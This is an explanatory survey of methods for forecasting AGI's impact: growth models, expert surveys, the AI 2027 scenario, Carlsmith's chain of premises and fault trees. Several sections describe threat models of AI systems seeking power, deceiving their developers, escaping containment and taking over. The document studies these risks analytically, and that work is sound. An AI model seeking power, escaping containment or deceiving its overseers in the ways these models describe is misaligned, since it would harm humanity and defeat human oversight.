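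They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against much confidence in this figure because it extends the models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested. The estimate is for both events happening, so if widespread automation has an 80% chance, the chance of explosive growth given automation must be about 63%. In 2021 Tom Davidson gave about a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect growth of just 3.5% a year even after rapid progress in AI.

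### Whether an essential task stays human

These economists all use similar mathematics, and most of the difference between their results goes back to the work that they leave to people:

| Model | Work that stays with people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 95%, measured by share of GDP, for ten years | 0.07 points a year more growth | Outside the formula |
| Korinek and Suh, long thick tail | Always some essential tasks | Grows about 2% a year | Keep pace with output |
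| Korinek and Suh, full automation | None | Grows 18% a year | Fall to the return on capital |
| Restrepo | Only supplementary work | Grows as fast as computing power | Stop at the cost of replacing the worker |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | None, or a small fraction | Can grow more than 30% a year | Outside the argument |

If even one essential task still depends on people, and they can't speed it up, it eventually limits the whole economy. Economists disagree about whether such a task exists, and tests of current systems can't settle the question, because a task that AI fails at today may only require more computing power. Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch. He imagines a tireless AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, and doubts that many people would still insist on a human one.

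The effect of full automation on wages depends partly on what society chooses. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people although machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. A forecaster then has to predict what voters and legislators will want, which is outside the model.

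### Long-run growth as a guide

Other researchers take the outside view and extrapolate from the long-run pattern of economic growth. In 2000 Robin Hanson described the growth of the world economy as a sequence of modes. In his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became 246 times as fast with the move to farming and another 144 times as fast with the move to industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson thinks the most likely cause of such a jump is AI, in particular computer emulations of human brains.

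Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the figures depend on how the curve is fitted to the data. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double, rather than the fitted 6.3.

David Roodman (2020) fitted a single smooth curve instead of separate modes. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and an equation in which a larger economy grows faster:

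growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + random shocks

Y is world output, and s and B are constants that Roodman estimated from the data. If B were 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large would grow twice as fast. Whenever B is above zero, output reaches infinity by a finite date, and the median date in his fit was 2047. He did not take infinite output literally. The result is better evidence that growth accelerated over the very long run than that it will accelerate again, because the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than the curve implies. Output estimates for ancient times are also partly guesswork.

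Erdil and Besiroglu explain both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. This feedback broke during the past century and a half, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI would restore it if people could use output to create more AI workers, as they once used it to feed more children. The old pattern is therefore relevant to AGI only if AI can replace people in essential work, including research. A forecaster who relies on Roodman's curve must still judge whether it can, which is the question that divides the economic models.

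William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for economics in 2018, looked in recent data for signs of an approaching economic singularity, a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth as computers replace other inputs. He reasoned that if one were approaching, productivity and wages should already be growing faster and faster, and income should be shifting from labour to capital, with computers and software making up a growing part of that capital. In papers published in 2015 and 2021, he found that the data failed most of his tests. Capital's share of income was rising, as was information technology's share of capital, but so slowly that a singularity seemed about a century away or more.

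Anyone can repeat Nordhaus's method every year, and a forecaster could say in advance which results would change her mind. But his data come from before the spread of generative AI, and the signs could appear late. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can grow normally until machines do most of the tasks and then change direction within a few years.

Electricity was slow to raise productivity because, as Aghion and Bunel describe, factories of the early twentieth century still drove their machines from one central shaft, as water mills had, and had to line the machines up along it. Productivity rose only when each machine had its own small motor, which let owners rearrange the factory floor and set up assembly lines. This change took about thirty years.

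A forecaster who applies the same delay to AI has to decide when AI began. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the mid-2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

### Would the pattern survive a different past?

Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing patterns of this kind with a "counterfactual resiliency check". The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have held. If not, the pattern is partly an accident, the forecaster's beliefs about history are wrong, or the pattern depends on an unstated assumption.

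Hanson's sequence does badly on this check. A different climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun an industrial revolution, probably a slower one, or Europe might have had little coal and industrialised much later. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Hanson's model either conflicts with the usual understanding of history or depends heavily on chance events.

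Hanson could answer that these stories mostly change the dates, whereas his forecast of the next mode's growth rate uses the ratio between growth rates. That answer works only if the ratios would have stayed about the same. They would have changed in the slow Greek revolution, and nobody has identified a mechanism that would make each mode a few hundred times as fast as the one before.

Moore's law passes the check more easily, except perhaps in a history without free markets. This may be because it rests on many more events than Hanson's sequence does. Thousands of engineers in competing firms contributed to Moore's law, so losing any one of them would have made little difference. Hanson's sequence depends on two or three transitions that each happened once.

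The thirty-year delay in electrification was partly an accident, since someone might have built good small motors earlier. But firms would still have had to redesign their factories, and that part of the delay should carry over to AI. The check can't confirm this, because it relies on the forecaster's own judgement of what could easily have happened. Two historians may disagree, for example, about whether Greece was ever close to an industrial revolution.

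### Choosing the class

An outside view requires a class of similar cases, and AGI resembles several. The choice often determines the result:

- If AI is like information technology in the United States after 1995, Aghion and Bunel calculate that labour productivity will grow 0.8 points a year faster.
- If it is like electricity in Europe in the 1920s, the figure is 1.3 points.
- If it is the next of Hanson's growth modes, output will double in days or weeks.

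The reference-class problem is that nothing in the historical record determines which class is the right one. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely justify their choice beyond saying that the cases look alike. They also cite evidence that the outside view makes predictions more accurate in some fields, but in those fields the class is usually obvious. A city planning a railway, for example, can look at how far other railways exceeded their budgets.

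A forecaster can narrow the choice of reference class by asking what caused the pattern and whether that cause is present again. Electricity raised productivity in factories that still needed workers, so it is a reasonable comparison for AI that helps people with part of their work. It is little help in predicting the effects of AI that replaces workers, because no earlier technology did that across the whole economy. Asking about causes requires a causal model, and much of the outside view's appeal was that it seemed not to need one. It is still an improvement, because people can then argue about the cause instead of how similar the cases look. Where they can't agree on a cause, the forecaster can report the result for each class. Those results range from 0.8 points a year to a doubling within weeks, so the historical record alone does little to narrow the forecast.

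### Political power

For some impacts there is neither a comparable model nor an agreed history. Restrepo's result that nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, for example, relies on the assumption of competitive markets, which require courts to enforce contracts and property rights as they do now. His proof can't show whether the owners would keep obeying elected governments, or whether governments would still need the consent of people whose work they no longer depend on.

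*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes three ways in which AGI could do far more political damage than earlier automation. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

Carvalho begins with economic concentration. Governments that fear falling behind a rival exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries. Because AI matters for defence, they merge with the security state. They could then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off access to their systems. Democratic institutions also come under pressure. In his account, elites accepted public education and other reforms partly because they depended on ordinary people as workers and soldiers, a reason that disappears if robots take over both roles. Finally, people who expect to lose to AI may stop learning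 difficult skills. Economists usually measure AI against a fixed human standard, but Carvalho suggests that the standard could fall, in which case AGI might bring no surge in growth.

Carvalho acknowledges that concentration follows only if leading AI systems remain expensive to build and hard to copy. Outsiders can monitor this by tracking how long competitors take to catch up and how much they spend doing so. His argument about elites does not need this condition, but it is harder to test. It assumes that the need for workers was an important cause of democratic reform. Historians dispute this, and they have no measure of how important it was compared with other causes, such as religious movements or the example of neighbouring countries.

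Carvalho's choice of precedent is an acute case of the reference-class problem. He rejects earlier waves of automation as a guide and compares AGI to colonialism, which destroyed the cultures and livelihoods of indigenous societies. A milder comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and so depend little on their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This comparison would suggest that the strength of a country's institutions when AGI arrives matters more than AGI itself. Citizens of today's democracies would at first still have the vote, which colonised peoples mostly lacked in the states that conquered them.

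## Expert judgement: surveys, tournaments and scenarios

Forecasters often ask experts which tasks humans will keep doing and which past case AGI most resembles, because neither models nor the historical record can settle these questions. Studies of expert performance suggest that the quality of the answers depends more on the kind of question than on who answers it.

### When experts judge well

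In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters and livestock judges tend to judge well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists tend to judge badly. He explained the difference by features of their tasks. Armstrong and colleagues applied his list to forecasts of when AI will arrive, which scored badly on almost every feature. Forecasts of AGI's impact do little better:

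| Experts judge well when | Forecasts of AGI's impact |
|---|---|
| The task repeats | AGI may arrive only once |
| They soon learn whether they were right | Some effects may take decades to appear |
| They judge things, not behaviour | The impact depends on what firms, voters and governments do |
| The thing they judge stays the same | AI systems change within months |
| They agree on what to look at | Economists look at wages and tasks, computer scientists at test results |
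| The problem divides into parts | Partly true, since one can estimate capability, adoption and effects separately |

Experts cannot practise predicting AGI's impact as weather forecasters practise predicting rain, but they can divide the problem into parts, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend this. They add that where experts judge badly, asking them to design a simple model and then relying on the model often gives better results.

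Credentials and relevant experience are weak guides on such questions. In 1955 four scientists, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Some of them had built computers or programming tools, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that their estimate would have seemed the most reliable at the time, but it was far too optimistic. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and correctly predicted that its optimism would fade.

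### A database of predictions and an error in its analysis

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI searched the internet for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these dates and found little agreement. Even without the predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

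Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in their 2014 paper, but the comparison was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, treating the 62 predictions marked as resting on "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

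Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, 13% of predictions fell in that range and half put AGI more than 75 years away. Each group is small, but the groups seem to differ. This doesn't show that working on AGI gives people better information about it, because optimists may be more likely to choose that work.

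### Five groups and three scenarios

Surveys can separate the question of how capable AI will become from the question of what would follow. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 with 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent to make them more representative changed the results little.

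Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

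A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how much regulation or habit would delay its use. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

Respondents forecast the American economy twice, first taking all their beliefs into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. Without a scenario, the median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% in every group. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0%. For the middle of the century, the median forecasts were:

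| Group | Growth, 2045–49 | Same, after rapid progress | Labour-force participation, 2050 | Same, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. When Karger and colleagues combine the economists' and AI experts' forecasts, the medians after rapid progress are growth of about 4% and participation of 55%. Part of the fall in participation would happen anyway as the population ages, so they estimate AI's part by comparing the economists' forecast after rapid progress with the economists' forecast of 59.2% after slow progress. The difference is 4.2 percentage points,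 or about 10 million people.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra point of annual growth economists forecast after rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than their forecast without a scenario. But no group's median is near the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible. In their written reasons, economists often mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the ageing population. Many were also very unsure, and the typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth after rapid progress.

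### What the economists disagree about

Suppose two economists expect different growth rates. They may disagree about how capable AI will become, about what capable AI would do to the economy, or both. Their overall forecasts can't reveal which, because each one combines several beliefs:

expected growth = P × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − P) × (growth otherwise)

Karger and colleagues give an invented example of two forecasters who disagree about growth. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it, or 4.4% overall. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%, or about 2.8% overall. If B adopted only A's probability of rapid progress, B's overall forecast would rise to about 3.8%, closing two-thirds of the gap. A and B therefore disagree mostly about how likely rapid progress is. The conditional questions make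 this comparison possible because they reveal each forecaster's probability of rapid progress and expected growth with and without it.

Karger and colleagues then applied the same idea to the real answers. They pooled the economists' forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
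| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Their disagreements are far more about outcomes within a scenario than about which scenario will happen. The economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, writing that the dispute "is about the AI, not about the economics".

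A rough calculation shows why disagreement about AI's progress contributes so little to disagreement about growth. A quarter of the economists put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. The median economist expects growth up to 2030 to be about one percentage point higher if progress is rapid, so moving from 6.7% to 20% would raise the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. If economists expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by almost 4 points. The result therefore holds for people who expect modest effects, but need not hold for someone who takes explosive growth seriously.

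Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree about the effects of "highly capable AI systems", which goes somewhat further than their figures support. They had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. The merged scenario accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement about growth within scenarios, and about four-fifths of the disagreement about participation. Some of this disagreement may have little to do with AI, since economists also differ about immigration, ageing and trade. Karger and colleagues point out that two people could imagine different abilities under the label "rapid", and that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have pulled forecasts towards the past.

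A second survey supports their main point. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions several hundred experts over three years, answered a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the first survey, but the median forecast of growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both.

### A tournament on catastrophe

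Participants in a forecasting tournament can argue with each other, whereas survey respondents usually answer alone. Some tournament questions are also resolved soon enough to check the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

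The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate.

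Both sides had heard the main arguments and still gave them different weight, so debate could do less to narrow their disagreement than if they had overlooked each other's evidence. No event in the months of the tournament could have shown either side to be wrong about 2100. Superforecasters who have seen many dramatic warnings fail may distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends in disaster, while experts who have studied the reasoning may find each step convincing. Selection probably also contributed to the disagreement, because people who believe that AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

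Both groups in the tournament also underestimated how well AI would perform on tests. In 2022 the AI experts put the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were also too low for three widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, although the experts were closer.

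The organisers found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so the experts' short-term accuracy gives little reason to think they are also more likely to be right about catastrophe. The AI questions are also few and closely related. Together they provide little more evidence than a single question would, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have got all of them wrong.

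Accuracy on short-range questions is evidence about only part of a long-range forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superforecaster gave AI a 20% chance of becoming dangerously capable this century and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 2%. If the results on short-range questions persuade her to raise the first number to 60%, the overall chance rises to 6%. She has good reason to move towards the experts, but she has learned nothing about the second number, which depends on what a capable AI would do and how people would respond.

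### Underestimating progress in 2026

Recent test results suggest that LEAP's median expert, like the tournament's participants, substantially underestimates AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026). But the experts are far from unanimous. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

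The panel's answers about time horizons suggest how such an underestimate can arise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the trend that Kwa and colleagues had measured up to 2025. But the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, so the next doubling or so would take about three years. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert holds both views, but together they imply a sharp slowdown. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

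Small differences in wording can also change what a survey measures. An early LEAP report presented the panel's answers about the three scenarios as probabilities, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 30% would choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" would answer 30% for "rapid", even though they saw no chance of it being the panel's main choice. The institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed this out. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automating every job takes longer than building machines that could do it, but a 69-year gap is surprisingly long because those machines could help with the work.

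If experts underestimate progress, the economists' 14% probability of rapid progress may be too low. Raising it to 50% would add only about 0.4 percentage points to their growth forecast for 2030, because they expect rapid progress to make little difference by then. Their forecast therefore depends mainly on their beliefs about what capable AI would do, which nobody has checked against test scores. Researchers could start to check such beliefs by asking for forecasts of what would happen under conditions that may soon be met. In a pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI systems achieved certain results in tests of AI research. Once a system achieves one of these results, anyone can compare the forecasts with what follows.

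### AI 2027

The surveys describe each scenario in a few lines, whereas *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a story in monthly or quarterly episodes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote what they expected to happen in the first few months, then worked out what would follow, period by period, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies, collected comments from more than 100 readers, and published separate calculations of computing power and the speed of progress.

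In AI 2027, a fictional American company has AI that programs better than any human by March 2027, uses it to speed up its own research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. AI 2027 did not claim that events would go this way. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for such developments, but their median dates were later.

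In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the story. They later put the figure closer to 75%. If the pace stayed at 65%, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, which means about March 2028 instead of March 2027. At 75%, it would arrive in late 2027.

These grades are a better record than most detailed forecasts of AI have. But the authors graded their own predictions, which can be unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's predictions and found the predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. The grades also cover only the early part of the story, which is mostly about capabilities and spending. They provide little evidence about whether an AI would deceive its developers or whether two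 governments would race, and the endings depend on both.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised the project's model of when AI would program better than people. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. As in the research equation with r above 1, the total time is finite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after

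4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. An AI that begins with a one-hour horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) after about 24 months, and one that begins with a one-minute horizon gets there after about 34 months. Starting with a horizon 60 times shorter therefore adds less than a year, whereas it would add more than two years if every doubling took 4.5 months. Titotal objected that there was too little evidence for building this acceleration into the model, and that the model's curve fitted past data badly. The authors accepted some of the criticisms, defended the idea that progress would accelerate, and published a new model in December 2025.

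### Why detail makes a story less probable

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a general claim because the story is easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although their scenario can't happen unless the first group's does too. The invasion made the suspension easier to picture by giving a reason for it.

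Each added detail lowers a scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 12% chance. A reader who finds each step of *AI 2027* believable should still expect at least one to be wrong.

A scenario's outcome can be probable even if the scenario itself is not. People could lose control of AI in a different year, at a different company, or without a race against China, and the probability of losing control is the total for all these routes. Readers may overestimate the probability of a story because it is vivid, but critics who multiply the probabilities of its steps and dismiss the danger ignore the other routes. Forecasters have to estimate the probability of the outcome separately from that of any one path to it.

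### Scenarios for preparation

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use AGI forecasts mainly to prepare for a range of futures. Military planners work out how they would respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and for which the country is unprepared. Sarma and colleagues also report that planning for harder cases often produces tools that work in easier ones. For instance, a plan for replacing a hacked payment system would also be useful after an ordinary failure.

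Preparing for a disaster requires less precise probabilities than predicting one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, so the planner doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2% or 20%. But she still needs some estimate of probability, because a government has time to plan for only a small fraction of the disasters it can imagine. Even calling a scenario "plausible" is a rough judgement of its probability.

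Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% forecast of an event is of little use to officials judging whether a particular decision would change the outcome, so they recommend asking what would happen under different policies. Karger and colleagues asked economists such questions about six policies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists expected a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one to raise labour-force participation in 2030 by two percentage points, and retraining for displaced workers to raise it by one. Yet 72% of them supported retraining and only 14% supported the job guarantee, which 57% of the public favoured. The economists evidently considered more than participation, such as the cost.

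A government can adopt retraining programmes without knowing which scenario it is in, because the economists expect at least a modest benefit either way. Other measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. A long halt to AI development might prevent a catastrophe if *AI 2027* is roughly right, but would delay new medicines and higher incomes if AI is safe and useful. To decide on such measures, officials need to know how likely each scenario is.

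## Combining the methods into one estimate

Forecasters have to combine several methods to estimate how likely a scenario is, because each method gives only part of the answer. If the scenario is that AI systems take control from humanity, philosophers can break it into premises, for example that some systems will have harmful goals and that people will fail to stop them. Mathematicians can rule out some outcomes by proof. Computer scientists supply models of how agents behave and measurements of what present systems can do. Forecasters then use probability theory to combine these parts into a single probability or a range.

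Anyone who relies on a proof about AGI has to judge how likely its premises are to be true. Degrees of belief therefore matter even when a bound has been proven, though Kornai, who combined proof with ethics, considers them irrelevant in that case.

### Chains of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what power would allow them to do. They might still be unable to do most jobs, so they need not be AGI. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

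| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
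| The loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported a total of about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The revision was within the range of about 1% to 40% that he had already found by putting low and high values into every premise. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Such unstable numbers help people find where they disagree, whether or not officials should act on them. For example, a critic who accepts his probability for every premise except the third, and sets that one at 10%, gets a total of 1.3%.

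The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account, which is hard to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three premises all depend on how hard AI systems are to control. If control is hard, each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. A forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely. Considered alone, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

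½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 26%

The first answer is too low because it treats the premises as independent. If the first premise is true, control is probably hard, so the forecaster should give the second premise 68%. If the second is also true, the third should get 76%. A link between premises can also lower the combined probability. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into restricting AI, which would make a complete loss of power less likely.

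The number of premises can also distort the result. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional premise tends to lower the product. Carlsmith checked for this by regrouping his argument into three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is a weak check, as he admits, because he was already used to his original numbers. But a forecaster who uses very few premises may overlook conditions that the conclusion needs.

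Carlsmith's product covers only one route to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI helps the wrong people to gain power. Other routes can matter more than a point or two. If there were three more, each with an invented and independent chance of 3%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

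1 − 0.95 × 0.97³ = 13%

### Fault trees and networks

A fault tree can represent many routes to an unwanted outcome at once. The analyst starts with the outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale example was a study of reactor accidents that American nuclear regulators published in 1975.

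Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for superintelligence. Each node is an event or a condition, and logic gates connect the nodes. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one of the things below it is enough. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all of these conditions:

- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
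- People build an AI that can begin this process.
- People fail to contain it.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from doing harm.

Further layers show how each condition could come about. For instance, the first self-improving AI might have a new design or copy a human brain, and a node labelled "other" covers anything else. Such catch-all nodes are a reminder that the list of routes may be incomplete, but it is hard to give a probability to something nobody has thought of.

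The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose two independent safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing. The probability of catastrophe is 9% if both must fail (an AND gate) and 51% if one failure is enough (an OR gate). Barrett and Baum did not know which gate applies to some measures for making an AI's goals safe, so they drew gates marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each version. Weighting the two versions equally in this example gives a 30% probability of catastrophe. The two gates are also easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or the superintelligence escapes, and in the next that both have to happen.

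They assigned no probabilities, because many of the inputs were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers a wider debate. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and how they affect each other, based on the literature and on talks with experts. Its software can take probability estimates.

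A Bayesian network can handle linked premises better than a simple chain can. Each node holds a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of its direct causes' values. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so Jackson and colleagues point out that such a network can't directly represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. AI that speeds up AI research is another example of feedback.

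### Putting numbers into the nodes

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to fill a model with numbers, and they have applied the method to cyberattacks. They calculate

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack, first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year. An attempt has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $62.5 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success at each step to 60%, the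 expected damage rises to about $259 million a year, roughly four times as much, although no input more than doubles.

The numbers for the case without AI come from past incidents where records exist, and otherwise from experts. Experts estimate AI's contribution by looking at a system's score on a test and judging how much such a system would help at each step. They give a most likely value and a range, and may revise both after a structured discussion. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a random value from every range, calculates the damage and repeats this thousands of times. The results show, for example, how likely the damage is to exceed $1 billion.

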